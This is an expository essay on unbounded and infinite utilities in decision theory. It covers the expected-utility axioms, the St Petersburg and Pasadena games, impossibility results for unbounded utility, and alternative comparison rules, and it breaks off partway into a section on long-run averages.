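# Unbounded and infinite utilities: how the results depend on the formal framework

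## What are unbounded and infinite utilities, and why do they cause trouble?

In decision theory and welfare economics, a utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is. Theorists can compare gambles by adding up the utilities of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and compare policies by adding up utilities over years and people. This works well for problems with finitely many parts. Utilities are unbounded when every outcome has a finite utility but no finite number exceeds them all. A utility is infinite when a single outcome, an endless sequence of benefits or a whole world has a value greater than every finite number. In either case, the sums can fail to give a usable answer, and options that look easy to rank then come out equal or unranked. Mathematicians have known of the problem since the early eighteenth century. Whether a repair works often depends on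 choices that look merely technical, such as which numbers can serve as utilities and in what order one adds them.

### Utilities, lotteries and the four axioms

A preference order doesn't show how much more someone prefers one option to another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that order, but so do 1000, 2 and 1. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to measure the distances between options. We can offer this person a ticket that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until she is indifferent between the ticket and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok lies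 three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1.

The ticket is a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes. Its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. For a lottery L that gives outcome oₖ with probability pₖ,

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + p₃u(o₃) + …

and for the holiday ticket this is ¼ · 0 + ¾ · 1 = ¾.

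Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked what a person's preferences must be like for this formula to represent them. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B", A ≻ B for "A is better than B", A ~ B for "A and B are equally good", and pA + (1−p)B for the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A, B and C may themselves be lotteries. The four axioms, close to the form in which Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state them, are these:

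- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other. A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order as it was. For every p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.
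- Continuity (also called the Archimedean axiom): if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a p between 0 and 1, inclusive, with pA + (1−p)C ~ B.

For a finite set of outcomes, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a real-valued function u such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). The function is unique once we choose a zero and a unit, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

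Every axiom is open to dispute. Many people violate Independence in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, and they don't seem irrational for it. Continuity, the axiom that matters most for what follows, rules out an outcome so bad that no risk of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. People often balk at this when the bad outcome is death and the gain is ten dollars, but the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. Continuity also lets a single number represent each outcome's utility. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that without it the other three axioms still give utilities, but these may be lists of numbers, compared entry by entry.

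The theorem applies only to a finite list of outcomes. If each outcome has a real-valued utility, one of those utilities is the highest, so utility cannot be unbounded above.

### Where the infinities come from

Suppose that every additional happy life adds the same amount of value, however many people already exist. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) gives this as an example of a view that bounded utility excludes. On this view, every outcome has a finite value, but utility is unbounded and there is no best possible outcome, because one can always add another life. This causes no problems when comparing individual outcomes, or lotteries with finitely many prizes, but it does for lotteries that spread their probability over infinitely many outcomes.

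In Pascal's wager, by contrast, a single outcome has infinite value. Blaise Pascal argued that one should bet on God's existence because the prize, eternal life in Heaven, is infinitely good. With such a prize, a lottery needs only two outcomes to violate Continuity. Let C be worth one dollar, B two dollars, and A infinitely much. A lottery that gives any positive chance of A, and C otherwise, is better than B. If the chance of A is zero, the lottery just gives C, which is worse than B. So no probability makes the lottery exactly as good as B, and Continuity fails.

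In the remaining case, there are infinitely many finite values to add up, with no probabilities or infinite prize involved. The values may belong to the days of an immortal's life, to an endless line of generations, or to the inhabitants of an infinite universe. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, calls a world "canonically infinite" if it contains infinitely many good things, each worth at least some fixed positive amount, and infinitely many bad things, each bad by at least some fixed amount. If the value of such a world is the sum of its parts, it contains an infinite quantity of good and an infinite quantity of bad. In ordinary infinite arithmetic, no human act, not even preventing a genocide, changes either total, because a person can add or remove only a finite amount of good or bad.

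Bostrom has a point that this last case is harder to escape than the wager. A person who declines Pascal's bet can say that she doesn't value Heaven infinitely, and that reply is enough if being rational only means acting on her own preferences. Someone who holds that the value of a world is the sum of its local values can't reply this way, because her theory implies an infinite total when infinitely many places each contain at least a fixed positive amount of good.

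### The St Petersburg gamble

Nicolaus Bernoulli described a first version of the standard example, with a die, in a letter of 1713, and the mathematician Gabriel Cramér simplified it to a coin in 1728. In the modern version someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if this takes n tosses, the player receives a prize worth 2ⁿ units of utility. The probability of needing exactly n tosses is 1/2ⁿ. So the expected utility is

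½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which passes every finite number. Yet half the time the player gets 2 units, and three times in four no more than 4.

Cramér's own version paid in coins (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), and his answer was that money matters less the more of it one has. If the utility of money is its square root, the game's expected utility is about 1.7, the same as that of a certain payment of about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli made a similar proposal in 1738, using a logarithm instead, in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, which gave the puzzle its name. Both proposals help only while the money prizes stay fixed. If the game pays 4ⁿ coins instead, the prizes are again worth 2ⁿ units under square-root utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, modern discussions therefore state the prizes in utility from the start and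 leave open what they consist of.

The gamble causes trouble even for a player who doubts that any bank could honour it. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers it is a liar. That is a reasonable view of the person making the offer, but a player who gives the offer even a one-in-a-billion chance of being genuine still faces an infinite expected utility. Every prize is finite, so the player can't reject the gamble on the grounds that an infinite prize is impossible. If the coin never lands heads, which has probability zero, the player gets nothing.

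In 2006, Alan Hájek and Harris Nover gave a direct argument for taking the infinite value seriously. Suppose the organiser calls the game off, with no prize, if heads has not come up by toss N. The expected utility of this shortened game is exactly N. The full game is better than every shortened one, since it pays the same when heads comes early and more when heads comes late. So anyone who accepts expected utility for ordinary finite gambles seems bound to value the full game above any finite amount. This has a consequence that the philosopher James Joyce has called absurd: the gamble is worth more than any prize it can pay, so its holder is certain to end up with something worse than what she had before the coin was tossed.

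### What a single symbol for infinity loses

The usual way to record a sum that grows without limit is to use the extended real numbers. These are the real numbers with two additions, +∞ above all of them and −∞ below. Adding a finite number to +∞ gives +∞, multiplying +∞ by any positive number gives +∞, and +∞ − ∞ has no value. Now compare three options:

- the St Petersburg gamble: 1 + 1 + 1 + … = +∞
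- the same gamble with every prize doubled: 2 + 2 + 2 + … = +∞
- a coin toss that gives the St Petersburg gamble on heads and nothing on tails: ½ · (+∞) + ½ · 0 = +∞

The gamble, the doubled gamble and a half chance of the gamble all tie, even though the doubled gamble pays more than the original for every possible number of tosses. The tie between the gamble and a half chance of it also contradicts the Independence axiom. Call the gamble G and getting nothing 0. G is clearly better than 0. By Independence, mixing each of them half-and-half with G must preserve the order, so ½G + ½G ≻ ½G + ½0. The left side is just G and the right side is a half chance of G, so the two cannot tie. A person who ranks lotteries by their expected utility in the extended reals therefore violates one of the axioms that were supposed to justify ranking by expected utility.

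Completeness also fails once losses are allowed. A coin toss between the St Petersburg gamble and its mirror image, in which the player pays 2ⁿ units instead of receiving them, would have an expected utility of ½ · (+∞) + ½ · (−∞). This is undefined, so the rule cannot rank the lottery against any other.

Pascal's wager has the same defect, since a one-in-a-billion chance of Heaven gets the same value as a certainty of it. *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (Herzberg 2011) addresses a related objection from Hájek. On some readings of Pascal, salvation should be so good that adding a finite benefit makes it no better, but a smaller chance of salvation should still be worse than a larger one. Giving salvation a utility of +∞ meets only the first requirement, and giving it a positive real number meets only the second. Herzberg replaces the extended reals with the hyperreal numbers,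 which extend the real numbers and include many different infinite and infinitely small numbers.

### Endless streams, Pareto and finite anonymity

Ties also arise without probabilities. A utility stream is an infinite sequence of utilities, one for each period or generation. The streams (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 2, 2, …) both sum to +∞, so they tie, even though the second is better in every period. In Bostrom's version, the periods are the days of an immortal person's life, and hardly anyone would choose the first life over the second.

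Ord argues that infinities tend to arise even if we don't assume a literally endless future. Suppose civilisation is certain to end and faces the same risk h of ending each year, so that it lasts about 1/h years on average. If we don't know h and consider every value between zero and some maximum equally likely, then the average of 1/h over those values is infinite. Very small values of h are improbable, but the futures they imply are long enough to outweigh their low probability.

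Economists who compare streams usually want at least two conditions, Pareto and finite anonymity. Under Pareto, stream x is better than stream y (written x ≻ y) if x is at least as good in every period and better in some period. Weaker versions exist, such as one that applies only when x is better in every period. Under finite anonymity, which requires impartiality between generations, swapping the utilities of finitely many periods leaves a stream's rank unchanged. So (5, 1, 1, 1, …) and (1, 5, 1, 1, …) are equally good.

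The sum in the extended reals gives +∞ to every stream of ones and twos like those above, in any order, so it satisfies finite anonymity but badly fails Pareto. The long-run average separates the stream of ones from the stream of twos, giving them 1 and 2 respectively. But it also gives 1 to (0, 1, 1, 1, …), so it doesn't reflect the loss to the first generation. Discounting, which multiplies each later utility by a smaller factor, can distinguish the streams in both cases, but it violates finite anonymity because it makes a benefit worth less merely for coming later.

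Extending finite anonymity to all infinite rearrangements would contradict Pareto. Take x = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and raise its second entry to get y = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). Pareto ranks y above x. But both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so rearranging infinitely many periods can turn x into y. If no rearrangement affected the ranking, x and y would be ranked equally. Anyone who keeps Pareto must therefore accept that some infinite rearrangements change a stream's value.

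### When the order of adding matters

Rearrangement can change a sum even when every number in sight is finite. The series

1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + ⅕ − ⅙ + …

converges to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Now take the same terms in a different order, one positive term followed by two negative ones:

1 − ½ − ¼ + ⅓ − ⅙ − ⅛ + ⅕ − …

Every term of the original series appears exactly once. Combining each positive term with the negative term right after it gives 1 − ½ = ½, ⅓ − ⅙ = ⅙, and so on. The series becomes ½ − ¼ + ⅙ − ⅛ + …, which is the original with every term halved, so the new sum is about 0.35.

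This happens because the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone add up to negative infinity. Mathematicians call such a series conditionally convergent. Bernhard Riemann showed in the nineteenth century that its terms can be reordered to sum to any chosen number. One adds positive terms until the total passes that number, then negative terms until it drops below, and then repeats the process. The terms shrink towards zero, so the overshoots do too, and the total converges to the chosen number.

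A gamble's expected utility can therefore depend on the order in which we list its outcomes. In 2004 Nover and Hájek described the Pasadena game, in which the player wins 2ⁿ/n units if the first heads comes on an odd toss n and loses 2ⁿ/n if it comes on an even one. Calculating its expected utility toss by toss gives the series above. They asked readers to imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards, which someone drops and picks up in a different order. The game is the same, but adding up the terms in the new order may give a different number. Tossing order is one natural choice, but it's hard to see why it should determine the gamble's value.

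### The formal framework

Behind every result about infinite utilities, then, there are mathematical choices that have little to do with what anyone values. A formal framework, in the sense used from here on, consists of four of them:

- The number system: Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, shows that some orderings with no real-valued utility function do have utility functions in a larger number system.
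- The lotteries admitted: if a lottery may have only finitely many prizes, every expected utility is finite even when utilities are unbounded, and the St Petersburg gamble never enters the theory.
- The order of summation: in Ord's hyperreal theory even the all-positive St Petersburg sum depends on it, since adding toss by toss gives an infinite number ω, while going through the utility levels 0, 1, 2, 3, … in turn gives roughly the logarithm of ω to base 2, which is far smaller.
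- The set theory: a complete ranking of all utility streams that satisfies both Pareto and finite anonymity requires the axiom of choice, a principle that lets mathematicians assume an infinite series of selections without giving any rule for making them.

The philosopher Davide Rizza has argued that these choices can reverse a conclusion. *Divergent Mathematical Treatments in Utility Theory* (Rizza 2015) re-examines work on discounting future utilities and on ranking states of information. Rizza finds that replacing standard analysis with nonstandard analysis, which is built on hyperreal numbers, gives opposite results, and that there are no purely empirical grounds for choosing between them. He concludes that impossibility theorems in economics are relative to a framework. That may well be right, but such a reversal can happen in two ways. A richer number system might rank the same options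 that the old one could not. Or the new framework might change which options are considered, as a theory restricted to finite lotteries does when it avoids the St Petersburg paradox by excluding the gamble.

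## Do the axioms of rational choice require utilities to be bounded?

The answer depends mostly on which lotteries the axioms cover. If every lottery has finitely many prizes, each has a finite expected utility even when utility is unbounded, and ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, also gives the converse, that any preferences over such lotteries satisfying the axioms have a real-valued utility function, even when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. The axioms don't require this function to be bounded.

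Continuity fails once we add the St Petersburg gamble G, which pays 2ⁿ units with probability 1/2ⁿ. Getting nothing (0) is worse than a sure prize of one unit (1), which is worse than G, so Continuity requires some p with pG + (1−p)0 ~ 1. This p can't be zero. We saw that G is better than the game stopped after N tosses, which is worth N. By Independence, a chance p of G is then better than a chance p of the stopped game, which is worth pN. If N exceeds 1/p, this is more than one unit, so no p works. We can build a similar gamble for any other utility function with no upper limit by picking prizes worth at least 2ⁿ.

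Anyone who applies Continuity and Independence to lotteries with infinitely many prizes, and who prefers G to its shortened versions, must therefore accept that utility is bounded above. One could instead give up Continuity, as believers in Pascal's infinite Heaven already must, but several arguments for a bound don't use Continuity.

### Savage's seventh axiom

The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known alternative to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory in 1954. He did not assume that people already have probabilities. His starting point is a set of possible states of the world and a set of consequences, and an act is any function that assigns a consequence to each state. If someone's preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms, both her probabilities and her utilities follow from them. In Fishburn's version, the axioms are roughly these:

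- P1: preferences among acts are complete and transitive.
- P2: a preference between two acts doesn't depend on the states in which they have the same consequence.
- P3: if one consequence is better than another, it is also better to get it in any event that the person considers possible.
- P4: someone who would rather bet on one event than on another would do so whatever the prizes.
- P5: at least one consequence is better than another.
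- P6: if g is better than f, we can split the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing either act on one of them, to any consequence at all, leaves g better.
- P7: if f is worse than every consequence that g can have, then f is not better than g. If f is better than every consequence that g can have, then f is not worse than g. Both also hold within any single event.

P1 to P6 are enough to derive expected utility for acts with finitely many consequences. They don't limit utility, but they also don't settle how to rank an act like the St Petersburg gamble. P7 extends the theory to all acts, and it seems harmless. Savage himself thought, when he wrote his book, that the seven axioms left utility free to be unbounded. Some years later he and Fishburn discovered that they don't. The proof is short:

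1. Suppose utility has no upper limit. P1 to P6 let us find separate events B₁, B₂, B₃, … with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, …. Choose consequences x₁, x₂, x₃, … such that xₙ has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and let f be the act that gives xₙ in event Bₙ.
2. This act is better than every consequence x. If we cap f's prizes at a high enough level, we get an act with finitely many consequences and an expected utility above u(x). By P7, f is at least as good as its capped version.
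3. Let g be the same act as f, except that in B₁ it gives something better than x₁. By the same reasoning, g is also better than every consequence.
4. So f is better than anything g can yield, and by P7 it is not worse than g. For the same reason g is not worse than f. The two are equally good.
5. But g gives something better than f in B₁, which has probability ½, and the same thing everywhere else. So g is better than f, which contradicts step 4.

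A mirror-image argument rules out utilities with no lower limit.

Step 1 assumes that f is one of the acts a person must rank. Savage's theory guarantees this because it includes every function from states to consequences, even acts no one could perform. In 1993 Peter Wakker showed that Savage's approach works with unbounded utility if we replace this full set of acts with a condition called truncation continuity. Roughly, if one act is better than another, it stays better when we cap its prizes at some high enough level. If utility is proportional to money, Wakker's theory covers all gambles with a finite mean, including normal distributions, but can exclude the St Petersburg gamble.

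### Two results that don't mention utilities

Savage's proof needs a good deal of machinery. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave two shorter impossibility results that start from a bare relation ≺ ("is worse than") between lotteries, without assuming that the relation is complete or transitive or that a utility function exists. His weak version has three premises:

- Antisymmetry: A ≺ B and B ≺ A are never both true.
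- Unbounded Utilities: there are outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂, X₃, … such that, measured from X₀, each one after X₁ is more than twice as good as the one before. That is, X₀ ≺ ½X₀ + ½X₁, and Xₖ ≺ ½X₀ + ½Xₖ₊₁ for every k from 1 upwards.
- Dominance: take lotteries A₀, A₁, A₂, … and B₀, B₁, B₂, …, and probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂, … that sum to 1. If Aᵢ ≺ Bᵢ for every i, then p₀A₀ + p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + … ≺ p₀B₀ + p₁B₁ + p₂B₂ + ….

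No relation satisfies all three. To see this, consider the lottery

L = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + …

1. Replace each prize in L with the lottery that Unbounded Utilities ranks above it: X₀ with ½X₀ + ½X₁, X₁ with ½X₀ + ½X₂, and so on. Call the result M.
2. Every replacement is an improvement, so L ≺ M by Dominance.
3. Written out, M = ½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₃) + ….
4. Now collect the terms. The probability of X₀ in M is ½ · (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = ½. The probability of X₁ is ¼, that of X₂ is ⅛, and so on. These are exactly the probabilities in L, so M and L are the same lottery.
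5. So L ≺ L, which violates Antisymmetry.

The proof sums only probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. The order of summation therefore doesn't matter, and the contradiction doesn't come from manipulating a divergent series. The premises also don't require utilities to be any particular kind of number, so giving the outcomes hyperreal utilities removes the contradiction only if it makes one of the premises false.

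Christiano's strong version addresses the response of giving up Dominance and treating all infinitely good gambles as ties or as incomparable. It replaces Dominance with a weaker principle: if every lottery in a mixture is better than some fixed outcome X, the mixture is better than X, and if every one is worse than X, so is the mixture. It also assumes that outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Suppose a lottery has prizes worth +1, −3, +9, −27, +81, … with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, 1/32, …, and compare it with an outcome worth 0. Each prize is twice as likely as the next, so the pair (+1, −3) has an average value of ⅔ · 1 − ⅓ · 3 = −⅓, and the pair (+9, −27) has an average of −3. With the prizes paired this way, every part of the lottery is worse than 0. But if we leave +1 on its own and pair −3 with +9, −27 with +81 and so on, the averages are +1, +9 and so on,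 and every part is better than 0. The weaker principle therefore implies that the lottery is both better and worse than 0.

The strong version does not apply to someone who thinks that outcomes can be arbitrarily bad but not arbitrarily good, but the weak version still does, with the signs reversed.

### What countable independence permits

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows that some preferences with infinite utilities are also compatible with Dominance, so the results above don't leave bounded utility as the only option. The paper's central axiom, Countable Independence, extends von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom to infinite mixtures. If each Yᵢ is at least as good as the corresponding Xᵢ, then the mixture of the Ys is at least as good as the mixture of the Xs with the same probabilities. If some Yᵢ with positive probability is also better than its Xᵢ, then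 the mixture of the Ys is better.

This axiom conflicts with any gamble that is better than all its own prizes, such as the St Petersburg gamble. If each prize is replaced with a copy of the whole gamble, the resulting mixture is just the original gamble. But each copy is better than the prize it replaces, so the axiom implies that the gamble is better than itself.

To find out which preferences avoid this, Russell and Isaacs define what it means for a lottery Y to be at least twice as good as X, relative to a worse baseline Z: an even chance of Y or Z is at least as good as X. Preferences are *limited* if no infinite sequence of lotteries exists in which each is at least twice as good as the last, relative to one fixed baseline, and no infinite sequence in which each is at least twice as bad. Their Equivalence Theorem concerns complete and transitive preferences over lotteries with finitely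 or countably many prizes. For any such preferences, these four conditions are equivalent:

1. They satisfy Countable Independence.
2. They satisfy the Extended Outcome Principle: we can add outcomes and extend the preferences to lotteries over the larger set so that every lottery is exactly as good as some outcome. The extended preferences must still satisfy ordinary Independence, and improving a lottery's prizes must still improve the lottery.
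3. They are limited and satisfy ordinary Independence.
4. Sequences of real numbers between −1 and 1, compared entry by entry, represent them. The sequences may be longer than any ordinary infinite list.

Russell (2020) proved in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* that conditions 1 and 4 are equivalent. Condition 2 fails for the St Petersburg gamble because the gamble has no fair price, meaning that no sure prize is worth exactly as much. The gamble is worth more than every finite prize. But any sure prize worth more than every finite prize, such as a priceless painting, is also worth more than the gamble, because the gamble is certain to pay out something finite. This is true whatever kind of number we use to measure value.

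If a single real number represents each utility, limited preferences are just preferences with bounded utility. But limited preferences also allow someone to think a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, and both better than staying at home. With only these three outcomes, she can't build an endless sequence of doublings, so she faces no St Petersburg gamble. Countable Independence therefore allows infinite value, but it rules out values that keep doubling forever, including an endless sequence of outcomes that are each infinitely better than the last.

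### A predictable loss of fifty dollars

Russell and Isaacs use the story of Lin to argue that supporters of unbounded utility should care about axioms for infinite mixtures. For Lin, two dollars are always worth twice as much as one. She owns ticket A for a St Petersburg game with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on. A stranger in Long Beach offers her $100 plus ticket B, for a game with a different coin, in exchange for ticket A. The ride there and back costs $50. The trip and trade would leave her with ticket B and $50, which she prefers to ticket A alone, so she goes.

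On the doorstep she reads that the B coin came up heads on the fourth toss, so ticket B is worth $16. The offer is now $116 for a ticket that she values above any finite sum of money. She keeps ticket A and goes home $50 poorer than if she had never left. Any other result would have had the same effect, so she could have predicted this before setting out. (If she prefers ticket A even to ticket B and $50, the same story works with the tickets switched.)

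Planning ahead doesn't always protect her. In a variant, the stranger comes to Lin, tells her how A turned out, and offers ticket B in exchange for ticket A and $100. Lin knows that she'll accept, whatever A turns out to be worth. But she now thinks that ticket B minus $100 is worse than ticket A minus $50, so she pays $50 to cancel the meeting, in effect paying not to learn how A turned out. She could have met the stranger, refused the trade and kept the $50.

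In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee described a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, against people with unbounded utility. His version requires infinitely many bets. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne replied that in puzzles of this kind every plan is worse than some other plan, so it's hard to blame a person for choosing a bad one. This reply doesn't apply to Lin, who has only a few plans to choose from. She ends up following one that is certain to turn out worse than staying at home, and no plan is certain to turn out better than staying at home.

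### Ways to keep unbounded utility

Lin could resolve in advance to make the trade whatever she reads on the doorstep, and then stick to it. *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* compares this to two standard puzzles. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a fortune in a closed box only if she expects the player to leave a second, smaller prize behind. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he expects to get paid afterwards. In both, people do better if they can commit in advance to something they will later want to avoid, so needing to commit is perhaps not a special problem for unbounded utility. This reply gives up the assumption that Lin acts at each moment on the preferences she then has. It can save her $50, but it doesn't affect Christiano's results, which concern preferences at a single time rather than a sequence of choices. The post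 also concedes that commitments are messy and risky, and that they may not work in every case. Russell and Isaacs regard them as "giving up", since Lin would follow decision theory only once, when she picks her plan.

Other philosophers deny that rationality places any demands on a sequence of choices. On their view, Lin at home and Lin on the doorstep are like two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can each choose sensibly and still do badly together. They therefore reject the inference from a predictable loss to irrationality. But the same inference supports the ordinary sure-thing principle, so anyone who rejects the inference loses one of the main arguments for expected utility in finite cases too.

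Restricting the lotteries gives up a different premise. If no lottery has more than finitely many prizes, then G, L and Savage's act f don't exist, and all the contradictions above disappear. But it is hard to say why real beliefs should fit this restriction. Someone who can't name a largest possible future population seems to have some credence in each of infinitely many sizes. A theory like Wakker's handles this better, because it allows infinitely many prizes as long as the expected utility is finite. However, if a lottery Y has an infinite expected utility and X a finite one, then pY + (1−p)X has an infinite expected utility for any p above zero, so even a one-in-a-billion credence that Y correctly describes the future violates the restriction. In the discussion of *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, one reader objects that Savage requires preferences even over physically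 impossible acts. The reply is that "physically impossible" usually means very improbable, since we might be wrong about physics. That reply seems right, and it makes the restriction hard to defend except as a convenience.

A more direct response is to keep the infinite lotteries and apply Dominance and Independence only to finite mixtures. There is a reasonable case for this. If a gamble is better than each of its possible results, then holding it is better than knowing how it turned out. Countable Independence rules out such gambles, so someone who accepts unbounded utility will think the axiom is too broad. But Russell and Isaacs argue that the reasons for the finite principle don't depend on the number of possibilities. A person who violates the finite principle can choose a plan that is sure to do worse than another, pay to avoid information, and ignore the advice of a better-informed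 friend who shares her values, and Lin does all three. Even looking out of a window answers a question with infinitely many possible answers, so it's hard to see why the reasons should apply only in finite cases.

In *Decision theory unbound* (2024), Zachary Goodsell defends unbounded utility in ethics. The paper re-examines the most basic principles connecting probability and value, and aims to show that unbounded utility is compatible with a desirable decision theory. By Christiano's weak result, any such theory must violate Dominance for infinite mixtures if it covers lotteries with countably many prizes and its outcomes include a sequence that more than doubles at every step. The same applies to rules that compare gambles without a finite expected value. A theory that leaves some of those gambles unranked still violates Dominance, because Dominance requires L to be worse than M. Ignoring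 very small probabilities violates Dominance even for finite mixtures, because combining several lotteries can push a prize's probability below the threshold and reverse the preference.

### What a bound costs

Bounding utility avoids all of this by giving up Unbounded Utilities. A popular argument for a bound is that it seems foolish to sacrifice a lot for a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Russell and Isaacs distrust this intuition because people are bad at responding to large numbers. In one well-known experiment, one group would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another would to save 2,000. The better argument for a bound is that it protects people like Lin.

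On the other side, McGee objects that if utility is bounded, there must be some date so remote that we should give up a thousand years of bliss starting then for a Snickers bar today. This assumes that the bar adds the same utility however long and happy our future is. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne give an example that doesn't need the assumption. Their Methuselah would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life is long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but no bounded utility function can represent them. Russell and Isaacs also find them reasonable, and end up undecided about their own principle.

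A bound also changes choices that involve no infinities. For example, if n million happy lives have a utility of n/(n+1), utility never reaches 1, and sure outcomes are still ranked by the number of lives. But nine million lives for certain have a utility of 0.9, so they are better than a 90% chance of a trillion trillion lives, or of any other number, if losing the gamble means no lives.

Choices can also depend on people whom they don't affect. Suppose we can add one million happy lives for certain, or take an even chance of adding three million. If nobody else exists, the sure option is better, with a utility of ½ against ½ · ¾ = 0.375 for the gamble. Now suppose that ten million happy people live on a distant planet that we can never affect. The gamble is then better, with a utility of ½ · 10/11 + ½ · 13/14, about 0.919, against 11/12, about 0.917, for the sure option. If utility is proportional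 to the number of lives, the gamble is better in both cases. An exponential function such as 1 − 2⁻ⁿ also makes the distant planet irrelevant, but it is bounded only above. If bad lives can make the total n negative, utility has no lower bound, and Savage's proof applies again from below.

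## Can gambles without a finite expected value be compared using real numbers?

Someone who rejects a bound on utility still has to choose between gambles that have no finite expected value. Several philosophers have proposed keeping real-valued payoffs and changing the rule for comparing gambles. Each rule ranks some pairs of gambles that ordinary expected utility can't, but the rules differ in which pairs they rank.

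The usual test case is the Pasadena game, from Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, with its alternating payoffs of +2, −2, +8/3, −4 and so on. We saw that the terms of its expected utility sum to log 2, about 0.69, in tossing order, and to other totals in other orders. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, add the same terms with two gains before each loss:

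(1 + ⅓ − ½) + (⅕ + 1/7 − ¼) + (1/9 + 1/11 − ⅙) + … = 1.5 log 2 ≈ 1.04

One could reply that tossing order is the right order. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2007) argues that decision theory is rightly sensitive to order, and that the real problem is that the theory gives several conflicting verdicts on the game. But we then need a reason to prefer one order, and the standard axioms don't supply it. Terrence Fine showed that they are consistent with any finite values for the Pasadena game, the St Petersburg gamble and the Altadena game, which pays one unit more than Pasadena whatever happens. Hájek and Nover point out in *Complex Expectations* (2008) that the axioms even allow someone to value Pasadena above the other two, although neither of them ever pays less. They had suggested in *Perplexing expectations* (2006) that further axioms might settle the Pasadena game's value, and the rules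 below are in effect candidates for such axioms.

### Adding up the differences

Colyvan (2008), in *Relative Expectation Theory*, compares gambles in pairs. Let X and Y be gambles on the same states, such as the possible numbers of tosses. If state i has probability pᵢ and the gambles pay xᵢ and yᵢ in it, the relative expectation of X over Y is

RE(X, Y) = p₁(x₁ − y₁) + p₂(x₂ − y₂) + p₃(x₃ − y₃) + …

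and X is better if this is positive. Altadena pays one unit more than Pasadena in every state, so its relative expectation is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. The Petrograd game, which pays one unit more than the St Petersburg gamble in every state, also comes out better by 1, whereas in the extended reals the two tie at +∞.

The rule also handles trade-offs. Suppose that a variant of the St Petersburg gamble pays 1.8 instead of 2 if the first toss lands heads, and one unit more than the original in every other state. Its relative expectation over the original is ½ · (−0.2) + ½ · 1 = 0.4. Vallentyne and Lauwers explain that this means only that it would be worth paying 0.4 units to exchange the original for the variant, not that 0.4 is being added to an infinite value.

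Colyvan's rule doesn't rank Pasadena against doing nothing, because the differences are then just the Pasadena payoffs, and their sum again depends on the order in which they are added. A more serious objection is that the rule depends on which payoffs of the two games occur together. Suppose Altadena uses one coin and Pasadena another. Any payoff of one game can then occur with any payoff of the other, the positive and negative differences both add up to infinity, and the rule no longer ranks Altadena above Pasadena, though it's hard to see why using a second coin should matter.

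Colyvan and Hájek, in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, suggest handling a similar problem by matching states that have the same probability, so that three tosses of one coin correspond to three tosses of the other. Meacham replies in *Difference Minimizing Theory* that a tiny bias in one coin would destroy the match, even though it should hardly affect the choice. Colyvan and Hájek conclude that relative expectation theory solves only some of the relevant problems.

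Meacham also objects that the rule applies only when the probabilities of the states don't depend on the choice. In his example, you can bet either one unit or two on tails at even odds. A friend tosses a fair coin if you bet one unit, but a coin with a two-thirds chance of tails if you bet two. The bigger bet is better, with an expected value of ⅔ against 0, but Colyvan's formula doesn't apply. As Meacham notes, this problem disappears in causal decision theory, which uses states that the choice can't influence, but the problem of the two coins remains.

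### Long-run averages

Someone who plays an ordinary gamble many times will almost certainly find that her average winnings approach its expected value. Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, takes the number that the average approaches as a measure of a gamble's value, and distinguishes two senses of "approaches":

- A gamble has the strong expectation v if, with probability 1, the running average converges to v.
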